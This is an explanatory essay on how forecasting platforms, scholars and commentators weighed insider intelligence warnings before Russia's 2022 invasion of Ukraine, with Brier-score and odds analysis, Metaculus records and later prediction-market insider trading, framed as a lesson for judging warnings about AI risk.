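# When Forecasters Discount Insider Warnings: The 2022 Invasion of Ukraine and Estimates of AI Risk

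## The warnings before the 2022 invasion

In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain publicly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Russia denied this, but invaded on 24 February 2022. The two governments based their warnings on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images, and published only a small part of that material. Newspaper readers, commentators and amateur forecasters therefore had to decide how much weight to give a claim they could only partly check.

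Forecasters in many fields have to decide how much to change a forecast when people with private information warn of a harm and the public cannot check the evidence. Ignoring the warning loses information, but accepting it completely means taking on the insiders' mistakes and motives as well. Ukraine is a good case to study because the dates of the warnings are on record and the outcome is known. Some researchers at artificial intelligence companies also warn of harms that outsiders cannot fully assess. The gravest of those harms have not occurred and may never occur, so nobody can yet say how good the warnings are.

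### What the governments said, and when

American officials first became worried in April 2021, when Russia moved large numbers of troops towards the Ukrainian border. William Burns, the director of the CIA, voiced that concern in public, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on American intelligence sharing. President Biden and President Putin met in Geneva in June, and most of the soldiers went back to their bases, so anyone who had predicted war in April had so far been wrong. But The Intercept reported that some troops and equipment stayed near the border, which made a later mobilisation easier. In July Putin published a long essay describing Ukraine as part of a single Russian nation.

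Russian troops returned to Ukraine's border in October and November. In mid-October Biden's advisers privately briefed him on a Russian plan to attack on several fronts, take Kyiv within days and remove President Zelensky. Officials told the public much less. On 3 November General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that an invasion was not imminent but that the size of the Russian force concerned him.

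Burns travelled to Moscow in the same week. Bertrand, Sciutto and Atwood, in *CIA director dispatched to Moscow to warn Russia over troop buildup*, reported for CNN that Biden had sent him to tell the Kremlin that Washington was watching the build-up, and to find out the reason for it. The Kremlin confirmed on 8 November that Putin and Burns had spoken, but said only that they had discussed bilateral ties and "regional conflicts", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin, CIA Chief Discuss Regional Conflicts* (2021). The public therefore knew of a rare trip and its general purpose, but not that, as Jones recounts, Burns had come home believing Putin had already decided to attack. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly on 20 November that Russia would invade in January or February.

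The best-known warning came on 3 December 2021, when the White House gave *The Washington Post* material that included an unclassified document, *Potential for 175,000 Russian Forces Near Ukraine* (2021). It came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies. ODNI analysts counted about 50 battalion tactical groups (units that fight independently, with their own armour and artillery) near Ukraine, or some 70,000 people. They expected up to 100 groups and 175,000 people, plus as many as 100,000 reservists. The offensive could begin as soon as early 2022, according to WITF's *US intelligence finds Russia planning Ukraine offensive* (2021), an Associated Press report. But officials also stressed that Putin's intentions were unclear and that they had no evidence of a decision to carry out the plan, according to *US intelligence sees Russian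 plan for possible Ukraine invasion* (2021).

From mid-January the disclosures came every few days, and many concerned pretexts and plots more than troop numbers:

- On 14 January the Pentagon said that Russia had already placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack on Russian speakers and blame Kyiv.
- On 20 January the United States accused four Ukrainian politicians and officials, two of them sitting members of parliament, of working for Russia.
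- On 22 January Britain said that Moscow was looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. The UK Foreign Office's *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022) gave the name of a potential candidate, the former member of parliament Yevhen Murayev.
- On 28 January American officials disclosed that Russia was building field hospitals and moving blood supplies towards the border.
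- On 3 February the State Department said that Russia might film a fake atrocity, with actors as mourners, to justify an attack. Its spokesman, Ned Price, described the video as one option that the Russians were considering, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022).

On 11 February Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Americans to leave Ukraine because an invasion could come "any day now". Intelligence agencies had just privately told the White House to expect it around 16 or 17 February. Russia then announced that some units were withdrawing. Biden replied on 15 February that the United States had not verified this, that more than 150,000 troops encircled Ukraine and that an invasion remained "distinctly possible" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden Providing an Update on Russia and Ukraine*, 2022). On 17 February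 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia was preparing to attack within days and might target Kyiv (Axios, *Blinken lays out Putin's playbook for Ukraine invasion at UN hearing*, 2022).

On 18 February, when asked whether Putin had made up his mind, Biden answered, "As of this moment, I'm convinced he's made the decision." The Washington Times (2022) noted that until that day he and his officials had stressed that they did not know. On 21 February, Putin recognised two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states and authorised Russian forces to enter them. The full-scale invasion began at about four in the morning on 24 February.

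The warnings thus grew much more definite over eleven weeks. In December American officials described a Russian plan to invade but said they did not know of any decision to carry it out. In late January the British government was still writing of Russia "as it considers whether to invade". Even someone who believed every official statement would have had grounds for near certainty only in the last week or so. A forecaster who put the chance of invasion at 40% in early January was not necessarily discounting the insiders.

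If The Intercept's sources are right, the officials were not hiding a firmer view. The sources said that classified CIA reports in December and January concluded that Putin had not yet committed himself, and that the agencies were not convinced he had until February. This is hard to reconcile with Jones's account of what Burns believed in November, though a director can form an impression before the agency reaches a formal judgement. Putin may also have decided before the agency concluded that he had. The officials would not say what intelligence they had used to date the decision, so outsiders still cannot settle the matter.

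### What anyone could see and what only governments knew

Russia's troop build-up was visible to the public. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, Russian soldiers posted on social media, and people in towns along the route reported the columns. Volunteer investigators such as the group Bellingcat collected this material and published how they analysed it. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, argues that they gave the American and British statements an outside check that earlier governments had lacked. Putin also publicly demanded guarantees that NATO, the Western military alliance, would not expand towards Russia's borders. On 17 February Moscow wrote that without legally binding guarantees it would have to respond with "military-technical measures", as The Washington Times (2022) reported.

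None of this settled whether Russia would attack, because a state may also send tanks to the border to frighten its neighbour into concessions. Satellite images could confirm the tanks, but, as Huminski points out, open-source analysts could not discover the Kremlin's intentions. Only governments had evidence about those: the routes of attack, the plan to remove Zelensky, the search for collaborators and, at the end, the order to attack. In January Burns privately gave Zelensky a warning more specific than any made public, that Russia meant to seize the airport at Hostomel, near Kyiv, and fly troops in.

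The line between visible and hidden evidence was not perfectly sharp, though. Pentagon analysts argued in the autumn that the deployment was far larger and more expensive than a bluff would require. Outsiders could have drawn the same inference, since they could see most of the facts behind it. The disclosure about blood supplies fell in between. It came from officials, but it was the sort of physical detail that distinguishes preparation for war from a show of force.

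The public had to take officials' word for the evidence they withheld. At the State Department briefing of 3 February, the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for evidence of the planned video. Price replied that he had "just delivered" it, meaning his own statement, according to Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022). Britain likewise declined to provide evidence for its claim of 22 January, the German broadcaster DW reported. When a journalist pressed Biden on 18 February about the basis for his belief, he said, "We have a significant intelligence capability," according to that day's White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden Providing an Update on Russia and Ukraine* (2022). The officials had a good reason to withhold evidence, since publishing an intercept shows the adversary which channel to close, but a government with no good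 evidence could have given the same answers.

The officials also wanted their warnings to change events. Price said the administration had disclosed the video plot hoping to deter it. If such a warning works, the predicted event does not happen, and the warning looks false. Huminski thinks the disclosures may have stopped some of the staged provocations, but nobody can show this. The warning of the invasion itself did not deter Putin, so it proved correct.

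### Terms for judging a forecast

An insider here is someone with access to relevant information that the public lacks. An insider warning is a statement by insiders that a harm is likely, made to an audience that cannot check all the evidence. People close to power do not always have inside information. Andrey Kortunov, who sat on a panel of foreign policy advisers to the Kremlin, told Sky News after the invasion that he had long thought a military operation "not plausible". Putin had sidelined him and his colleagues. American analysts reading intercepted messages were better placed than he was to judge whether Russia would go to war.

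A crowd forecast is a single probability computed from many people's forecasts or from the prices at which they trade. On 10 December 2021, a public forecasting platform opened the question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021). The platform combined 736 forecasts from 174 people into one figure for each day, and the last figure was 89%. Such forecasts depend heavily on the question's wording. This question required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, and it counted the separatist areas in the east but not Crimea. A question with a lower threshold might have resolved on 22 February 2022, when Russia was sending forces into those areas.

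Forecasters often begin from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. If, hypothetically, states had massed large forces on a neighbour's border in twenty earlier crises and invaded in four, the base rate would be 20%. Estimating from such a record is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case, such as field hospitals, blood supplies and demands that NATO was unlikely to grant. The outside view helps forecasters avoid being swayed by a vivid story, but it depends heavily on which cases they count as comparable. A forecaster who compares the winter of 2021 with the build-up of spring 2021, which ended without an invasion, will start with a much lower estimate than one who compares it with Russia's 2014 move into Crimea, which ended in annexation.

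Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. They are useful here because evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the forecaster started. Moving from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which is a large change for a single piece of evidence to justify.

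After the event, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The RAND platform's final forecast of 89% scores (0.89 − 1)², or about 0.012. If Russia had not invaded, the same forecast would have scored 0.89², or about 0.79. (Some platforms add up the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) A crowd's last forecast is usually its easiest, so it is fairer to average the score over all the days the question was open.

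The formula also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who privately believes 30% therefore gains nothing, on average, by announcing 5% to sound sceptical or 90% to sound alarmed.

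A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happened, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging this takes many forecasts, so one invasion cannot show whether anyone was calibrated. A person who gave a 30% chance of invasion in January 2022 gets a poor Brier score for that question but may have a good record across a hundred others. A pundit who was certain of war may be just as certain about every prediction they make.

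Different groups responded differently to the warnings before the 2022 invasion. Volunteers on forecasting platforms gave probabilities and revised them as the disclosures arrived. They did better than the many prominent commentators who argued, without giving probabilities, that Putin would not invade. Most European governments also doubted the warnings, although they received more of the intelligence than the public did.

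## How prediction platforms forecast the invasion

Several websites published free, running probabilities that Russia would invade Ukraine. Their figures often differed, partly because the sites combined opinions in different ways and asked different questions.

### How a platform turns many opinions into one number

A polling platform asks each participant for a probability and combines the answers. Metaculus, a large public platform, publishes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open and INFER (now the RAND Forecasting Initiative) also poll volunteers. The company Good Judgment grew out of a research project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that won a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. It calls its most consistently accurate participants "superforecasters". Most people on these sites earn points and a reputation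 but little or no money.

Some platforms also give more weight to forecasters with strong track records. Metaculus did this in a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction. INFER changed its formula in the same direction in February 2022, according to that month's Forecasting Newsletter (2022).

A prediction market sells shares that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% will buy at 36 cents, because each share should earn 24 cents on average, and this pushes the price up. People who think the price is too high buy "No" shares, which pushes it down. The price at which the two sides balance serves as the market's probability. Manifold, then only a few months old, used play money, as *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* explains. Insight Prediction, also new, used real money.

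One unusually well-informed person can move a market much more than a poll. Suppose 900 people have answered a poll, and one of them learns for certain that the invasion will happen. That person can raise their forecast from 50% to 99%, but the median of the 900 forecasts will hardly change. In a market, the same person can keep buying until the price approaches $1 or their money runs out, although someone who is rich, confident and mistaken can push the price just as far.

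### The Metaculus record

Metaculus left the fullest record. Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) opened on 11 December, eight days after the White House released its estimate of 175,000 troops, and 1,157 people eventually took part. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community's forecast on five dates. The odds and Brier scores in the table are calculated from those forecasts.

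| Date | Community forecast | Odds of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 12 February 2022 | 65% | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| 19 February 2022 | 75% | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| 22 February 2022 | 89% | 8.09 | 0.01 |

The odds rose about fifteenfold, from 0.54 to 8.09, but most of that rise came late. They took 37 days to double, from 12 December to 18 January. They then multiplied by 2.7 in the three days after 19 February, as Putin recognised the separatist regions and authorised troops to enter them. Without that jump, the odds would have risen less than sixfold. Much of the crowd's confidence therefore came from Putin's public actions, which followed months of American warnings.

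The Metaculus community forecast was 52% on 18 January. It was 44% on 31 January and 49% on 2 February, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander that covers forecasting, so Metaculus's description of the forecast as "steadily increasing" is not quite right. The estimate fell even though the United States and Britain made their claims about Ukrainian collaborators, a pro-Russian replacement for Zelensky and blood supplies near the border in the last two weeks of January. This is the best evidence that Metaculus users discounted the insiders, but it is not conclusive, because American and Russian diplomats were also negotiating in January and a careful forecaster might have expected the talks to help.

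The forecast looks mediocre when scored over its whole life. If the probability moved in a straight line between the seven known dates, its average Brier score from 12 December to 22 February was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every day. On Metaculus's own scale, which uses logarithms instead of squares, the community's baseline score was −6.1, also slightly worse than the zero earned by a constant 50%. The crowd still did far better than anyone who treated the invasion as a remote possibility. A commentator whose "it won't happen" meant 10% would have had a Brier score of 0.81 on each of those days.

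On 18 February, the day Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, the community median was 79%. The Metaculus Prediction, which drew on more than 4,500 forecasts from over 900 people and favoured those with good records, was 65%. Weighting people by their record halved the odds and worsened the day's Brier score from 0.04 to 0.12. The better forecasters may have had sound reasons for caution that happened to mislead them this time, or the formula may have been slow to take in new forecasts.

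By then the forecasters had much more evidence than Biden's statement. Many Russian units had moved from their assembly areas into attack positions. The United States had moved its embassy from Kyiv to Lviv, Russia had told its own diplomats to leave Ukraine, and at least 34 countries had asked their citizens to go. A bridge had just been built over the Pripyat river in Belarus, close to the Ukrainian border. Other signs suggested an invasion was less likely. Russia claimed to be withdrawing troops, some financial markets had begun to recover, and China had kept its embassy in Kyiv open. Biden's statement does not seem to have changed the crowd's forecast much by itself, since Metaculus gives the next day's forecast as 75%. But the figures were fluctuating so fast that a difference of a few points means little.

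A Metaculus user wrote that they had moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February "entirely" because of the site's estimates and the discussion beneath them. The community forecast of an invasion was about 65% at the time. Forecasting Newsletter reported that this became the site's most upvoted comment. Leaving home for a few weeks is much less bad than being caught in a siege, so a forecast could be useful without being close to certain.

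### Why the platforms are hard to compare

INFER's final forecast was also 89%, but it is hard to compare with the Metaculus figure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative closed the question on 28 February, four days after the invasion began, so the final figure may include forecasts made after the war had started. The question's threshold of 50,000 troops also ruled out a limited incursion, and in the first days nobody outside government could easily count the troops. Old forecasts from people who had stopped visiting the site may also have lowered the figure. Alexander noticed that INFER's forecast drifted upwards all winter and barely responded to news, while the forecast from Good Judgment's superforecasters responded the most.

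On Good Judgment Open, a user called Nick-Nolan (2021) proposed a question, *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO*, about whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russian forces of invading. It set no minimum number of troops, which made a "yes" easier to reach than on INFER, but the deadline was seven months earlier, which made it harder. Forecasters also had to divide their probability among four answers: no invasion, an invasion of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions only, an invasion of other territory only, or both. The 377 participants finished at 100% on the correct answer, which shows only that the site was still taking forecasts when the answer had become obvious.

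Differing deadlines make the platforms' forecasts harder to compare. Manifold ran one market on an invasion before the end of February and another on an invasion at any time in 2022. An undated snapshot that accompanies Manifold's *Will Ukraine fulfill its obligations with respect to Donetsk and Luhansk Oblast* shows them at 39% and 63%, implying a 24% chance of an invasion between March and December. Alexander reported that Manifold stood at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the war. He ranked it below the other platforms, but did not say which deadline applied to the 36% figure. If it came from the February market, comparing it with Metaculus's year-long question was unfair. Alexander noted that some people considered a later invasion unlikely, since Russia could not keep its troops at the border indefinitely and would have had to send them home and bring them back for a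 summer war. If they were right, the deadlines made little difference. Without that assumption, he found it hard to say how the platforms compared, and he urged them to word their questions alike.

Even if the platforms had asked identical questions, one invasion could not have ranked them reliably, because a site that predicted war in every crisis would have outscored them all. Insight Prediction stood at 78% on the eve of the invasion and Metaculus at 89% two days before it. An invasion is only 1.14 times as likely if the true chance is 89% as it is if the true chance is 78%, so the 2022 invasion is very weak evidence that Metaculus is the better forecaster. The ratio is still only 1.8 when Metaculus is compared with a site at 50%.

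Large bets make the problem worse. One big bet on the invasion was enough to put a forecasting team fourth on Insight's leaderboard, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. Records over many questions are much better evidence of skill than a single bet or charts about Ukraine. The same page reports that one Samotsvety member's average Brier score on Good Judgment Open was more than a third lower than the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* reports on a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events, including the invasion.

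### What forecasters said about their own mistakes

Clay Graubard, who ran the geopolitical forecasting site Global Guessing, did much better than the platforms. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2022, he said he had put the chance of invasion at 62% around 1 January. He lowered his estimate during the month as American and Russian officials discussed European security and as France and Germany tried to revive their talks with Kyiv and Moscow. Those efforts failed, and he raised it to 88% by the start of February. He passed 90% by 12 February and reached 99% or more on 20 or 21 February. His forecast at the start of February had a Brier score of about 0.01, while Metaculus's 49% scored 0.26.

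Graubard credits the time he spent and the theory he started with. Towards the end he worked on this question for eight or nine hours a day. He began with an idea of what each side wanted and what it would give up to get it, so he knew what to watch for: whether Zelensky would grant the separatist regions autonomy, whether Washington would offer Russia security concessions, and whether it would commit itself to defending Ukraine. He thought other forecasters read the same mass of news without a model for interpreting it. In his view, a forecast of 33% two weeks before the invasion was probably a mistake, though he concedes that only a long track record could prove it.

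He wondered whether 40 hours of that effort had been worth spending to raise his forecast from 96% to 99%. His Brier score barely improved, from 0.0016 to 0.0001. But his odds rose from 24:1 to 99:1, so he was claiming to have ruled out about three quarters of the remaining chance that Russia would not invade. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who took part in the same interview, worried about forecasts that high because there are always possibilities that nobody has thought of.

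In January a podcast co-host asked de Neufville whether Russia would invade. By his own account he answered, in effect, "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He later attributed this to mirror-imaging, the assumption that other people see the costs, facts and goals as the analyst does, and said that many good forecasters he knew had made the same error. Small physical details changed his mind, including the blood supplies and a change in the rules for Russian conscripts. He also suggested that crowds are slow partly because the volunteers have full-time jobs and families, so many of them don't find time to revise a forecast when the news changes.

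Graubard also compared the platforms and called the result "not the forecasting community's finest hour". Forecasting Newsletter doubted that this was fair, because the comparison left out real-money markets such as Insight, where the newsletter's author and his team had won $20,000. Their win is a good defence of the team but not of the platforms, since Insight's price implied a lower chance of invasion than Metaculus's forecast did.

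In a post quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), Insight's founder, Douglas Campbell, wrote of the experts who had called war imminent, "They were right and we were wrong." Campbell, an economist, was teaching in Moscow when the war began. Trading in the market had reached nearly $400,000. One trader had bought the great majority of the "No" shares, and possibly all of those still outstanding at the end. On a small new site, one such person can hold the price down for weeks. Campbell also blamed himself for not buying "Yes" shares. He was left holding too many "No" shares because he had been supplying both sides of the market. In his view, the people who made $20,000 could have made $200,000.

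They may have passed it up because they feared that Insight would not pay. The newsletter warned that the site could be a scam, though its author was fairly sure that it was not. A buyer who was 95% sure of war but saw a 15% chance that the site would never pay would have valued a $1 share at only 81 cents. On those assumptions, a price of 78 cents looks like a reasonable discount for the risk, so it is weak evidence of what traders believed. Privately arranged bets paid out at least another $444,000, all from one person, apparently the trader who had bought the "No" shares on Insight.

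### Why secret information hardly reached the numbers

Officials with classified intelligence had almost nowhere to trade on it in 2022. Global Guessing's *Interlude* listed just two real-money markets on the invasion: Insight, which was new, and Futuur, which had few users. Polymarket, a much larger cryptocurrency-based market, avoided direct questions about the war, and Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, had no markets on Ukraine. An intelligence officer who bet on Insight or Futuur would have risked prison for a modest profit that the site might not pay out.

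Polling platforms gave insiders even less incentive to reveal what they knew, since they paid almost nothing and one intelligence officer's forecast would barely have shifted the median. The poll figures therefore mostly reflected public evidence and forecasters' trust in official statements. These figures show how far the warnings persuaded careful amateurs, but they are not independent evidence of what the CIA knew.

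Some forecasters also had a reason to think that classified information adds little, because superforecasters were widely said to have beaten intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts could read secret reports. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) reports a more complicated finding by Arb, a research consultancy. Tetlock's project did outperform the intelligence community, but partly because it combined its forecasts better. The result therefore does not show that secrets are useless, and it is even weaker evidence about a case like Ukraine, where the missing evidence concerned one man's intentions.

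An outsider could still have trusted officials more. Richard Hanania, an American political commentator who usually distrusts his country's foreign policy establishment, put the chance of invasion at 65% on 2 February, when Metaculus was at 49%, and at 95% just before the war. He attributed his high estimates partly to "determining that American intelligence was likely correct" and partly to his low expectations of diplomacy. He criticised friends who had dismissed well-informed analysts because of their affiliations and had not looked at the satellite images.

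### Insider trading in 2025 and 2026

Prediction markets have since grown enormously, and people appear to be using secret information to trade on them. Most of the evidence is circumstantial, such as new accounts, large bets and very good timing.

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An account only days old had bet on his fall from power hours earlier and made more than $400,000, according to Muir's *Did White House insiders bet on the Iran war*. Rumours about the owner's identity came to nothing. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Six Polymarket accounts had bet on military action hours earlier and made $1.2 million between them, according to Puckrin's *Prediction markets caught insider traders in real time* (2026). Hammerhead Intelligence's newsletter *Who Knew?* (2026) puts the profit nearer $1 million and adds that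 all six accounts were newly created. A trader who had bet against an attack for months lost $6.5 million.

These facts are suspicious but do not identify anyone. Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026) reports more than $529 million in bets on when the bombing of Iran would start. With so much money bet, some new accounts were bound to guess the right day by luck, and journalists naturally write about the winners. But luck is a less plausible explanation for six new accounts all making the same bet within hours of the attack.

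Insiders can also tamper with the source that decides a bet. In November 2025, Polymarket was using a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, to settle a bet on the war in Ukraine. Responsible Statecraft reported that someone made an unauthorised change to the map on the night of 15–16 November, and that the change was gone by morning, after Polymarket had paid the winners. The institute acknowledged the edit without mentioning gambling, then removed a researcher's name from its website.

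Some insiders trade even when they can't make money. *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* reports that in 2023, people who knew about a forthcoming public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI bought shares in a play-money market on Manifold, and their trades revealed that the statement was coming.

Puckrin, who runs a cryptocurrency media company, argues that the markets exposed the suspicious trades and that Congress should not shut the markets down. Finance Magnates' *War, Wagers, and the Risk of Insider Bets* quotes Polymarket's founder defending the markets as a source of information, even in war zones. It also quotes the chairman of the federal commodities regulator, who insists that event contracts fall under his agency's authority.

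But insiders can make large profits without moving a market's price enough to warn others. One trader whom Orato names turned $87,000 into about $553,000 on the Iran attack. If that trader held all the shares until they paid out, the average purchase price was about 16 cents, so the implied probability was roughly 16% while someone who may have known better was buying. This is easier in a larger market, because more people are willing to sell at the old price. The betting on Iran was more than a thousand times larger than Insight's entire invasion market, where a single $87,000 bet would have moved the price sharply.

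The suspected insiders in 2026 seem to have traded on their own government's operations only hours before they began. American officials in December 2021, by contrast, had seen a foreign leader's plan and were still unsure whether he would carry it out. If a market as large as today's Polymarket had existed then, Russian officers might have bet on the invasion in the last hours before it began, but the CIA's doubts and suspicions would have been much less likely to show up in the price in time for someone in Kyiv to use them.

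Market prices are now harder to use as a check on official warnings. In 2022 the platforms and the governments were largely separate sources, although forecasters read the governments' statements. If a price rises after a warning today, the buyers may be traders reacting to the warning, independent analysts who agree with it, or colleagues of the officials betting on the same intelligence. Only the analysts' trades would independently confirm the warning, and readers can't tell from the price which group is buying.

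## Why commentators thought an invasion too costly to happen

Most of the prominent commentators who doubted the warnings argued that an invasion would do Russia far more harm than good. They were right about most of the harm. Their view was less common among informed observers than people later assumed.

### What scholars and the public expected

For *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) polled international relations scholars at American universities between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022. They asked whether, in the next year, Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine "where it is not currently operating". Of the 378 scholars who answered, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. Their median confidence was 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

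An open Russian attack confined to the Donbas would have counted as a yes, so the share who expected the full-scale invasion that came may have been below 56%. Only 16% of the scholars contacted replied. The pollsters asked the other half of the sample about China and Taiwan, and only 11% expected China to use force within a year, so the respondents were not pessimistic about everything.

Scholars had done much worse in 2014. Between 24 and 27 February that year, the same polling project asked 905 of them whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine's political crisis, and 14% said yes. Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea, on 28 February. According to an analysis on the political science site Good Authority, specialists on Russia or on security did somewhat better than their colleagues, and scholars at the 25 top-ranked universities did worst. The analyst warned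 against making much of this, since a group that suspected military plots in every crisis would also have been right. The rise from 14% to 56% in 2022 probably had several causes, including Russia's seizure of Crimea and weeks of warnings from American officials.

The public was at least as ready as the experts to expect an attack. In a late January YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 51% said Russia would invade Ukraine, 9% said it would not and 40% were unsure (*Daily Survey*, 2022). At about the same time, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed more than 5,500 people in seven EU countries. Majorities in every country except Finland expected an invasion that year (Euronews, 2022). These majorities were narrow in France, Germany and Italy, and 73% in Poland. The polls do not show that the public understood Russia better than the experts did. Nearly half of the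 Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the conflict, and many of those who expected an invasion may have just believed the news.

Published forecasts leaned the other way. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed what scholars, think-tank analysts and regional specialists wrote between late 2021 and the invasion. They found that the overwhelming majority thought an all-out invasion improbable, and a great many gave its cost as their reason. The survey covers prominent, mostly English-language forecasts and is not a random sample, so it yields no percentage to compare with the poll. *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?* (2022), a journal article on Western think tanks, classifies only two of nine assessments from 2021 as treating an invasion as likely or relatively likely.

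### What the commentators forecast

On 16 November 2021, GZERO Media (2021) said that Putin would not invade Ukraine again because the costs almost certainly outweighed any conceivable benefits. Thompson's *Forbes* column, *Why Putin Won't Invade Ukraine*, listed the costs of an invasion: a burdensome occupation, a reinvigorated NATO, severe sanctions and anger in Russia over casualties.

The political scientists Greene and Robertson (2021), in *Russian opinion may check Putin's ambition in Ukraine*, were more careful. They thought Putin's speeches pointed in too many directions to be a guide, so they looked at his political interests. In 22 years he had put his hold on power first, generally avoided unpopular actions, and kept his foreign wars short or left the fighting to proxies and mercenaries. Only 17% of Russians thought that Russia and Ukraine should share a government. Greene and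 Robertson concluded that a radical shift towards war was unlikely, though not impossible.

On 10 December, Frederick Kagan and his co-authors at the Institute for the Study of War judged Putin "very unlikely" to invade unoccupied Ukraine that winter, in the first part of its *Forecast Series* (2022). They argued that such an invasion would be Moscow's largest and riskiest operation since it entered Afghanistan in 1979, and that even if Putin won, he would have to rebuild the country and set up a new government. The next day they conceded that the visible preparations and reported intercepts made an invasion look like an obvious possibility, but objected that Putin "is rarely so obvious". On that reasoning, stronger evidence of an attack could count as evidence of a bluff. On 27 January, the institute's *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine* again forecast no full mechanised invasion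 that winter and marked the forecast "unchanged".

The military strategist Edward Luttwak explained four days after the invasion that he had disbelieved the warnings because Russia had too few troops (Luttwak, 2022). American officials had put the Russian force first at 127,000 and then at 150,000, but he thought that seizing all of Ukraine in one blow would take at least half a million well-trained soldiers. He was right that the force was too small. Scott Alexander, who graded the pundits on Astral Codex Ten, praised him as the only person he had seen arguing repeatedly that conquering Ukraine would be very hard. But Luttwak had also called the American intelligence agencies "hysterical" and assumed that Putin, being "not a fool", would see the problem too.

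Richard Hanania correctly predicted the invasion but misjudged how the war would go. He put the chance of invasion at 78% on 16 February, when Metaculus stood at 60%, and at 90% on 19 February, when Metaculus stood at 76%. He expected Ukraine to fall quickly and argued that a country with such a low birth rate would not sustain an insurgency. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, also expected the invasion and predicted that resistance would collapse within a week. Alexander gave his best grade, a B+, to Dmitri Alperovitch, a Russian-American cybersecurity executive whom several of the blog's readers had named as one of the most consistent predictors of an invasion. Alperovitch had written little about how the fighting would go.

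In a quick search, Alexander found no pundit who had predicted both the invasion and the strength of Ukrainian resistance. This is probably because the easier a pundit expected the war to be for Russia, the more reason they had to expect Putin to attack. To get both right, a forecaster had to expect a hard fight and also believe that Putin expected an easy one.

Some sceptics doubted that Russia would invade for reasons unrelated to cost. The journalist Michael Tracey distrusted American officials because of their past claims about Russia. He also gave weight to the views of Ukrainian politicians, one of whom had told him that panic was a greater danger than invasion.

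### The argument, premise by premise

The rational-actor argument is the inference that someone will not do a thing because its costs to them would exceed its benefits. French officials relied on a version of it, as did most of the analysts in Driedger and Polianskii's survey. Applied to Putin, it has four premises:

1. An invasion would cost Russia, and Putin's own regime, enormously.
2. Putin knew this.
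3. He weighed the costs and benefits much as the analysts did.
4. He had cheaper ways of getting what he wanted.

If all four were true, he would not invade.

The predicted damage to Russia did occur. Driedger and Polianskii conclude that the country suffered enormous losses in lives, money and reputation. In November 2021, one Russian analyst published a forecast that listed seven consequences of a war, including a prolonged conflict, diplomatic isolation, unprecedented sanctions and a Ukrainian society united against Russia. Soon after the invasion, the same analyst wrote in The Moscow Times that all seven had come true in some form. The analyst had still thought an invasion improbable, and blamed that error on misjudging the decision-makers' attitudes.

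The war harmed Putin himself less than forecasters expected, at least at first. His approval rating rose from 63% to 71% between November and the eve of the invasion, according to Good Authority's *Will Russians continue to support Putin's war in Ukraine?*, and Sokhey (2022) reports a sharp increase once the war had begun. These figures may be unreliable, since Russians may not answer pollsters freely in wartime. Tuncdogan (2025) argues in *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk* that most leaders depend on insiders who can remove them, but that Putin had replaced many of his with loyalists over two decades. A failed war therefore threatened him less than it would have threatened a newer leader. Russia specialists knew this, but they treated it as background and kept calculating the costs to the state.

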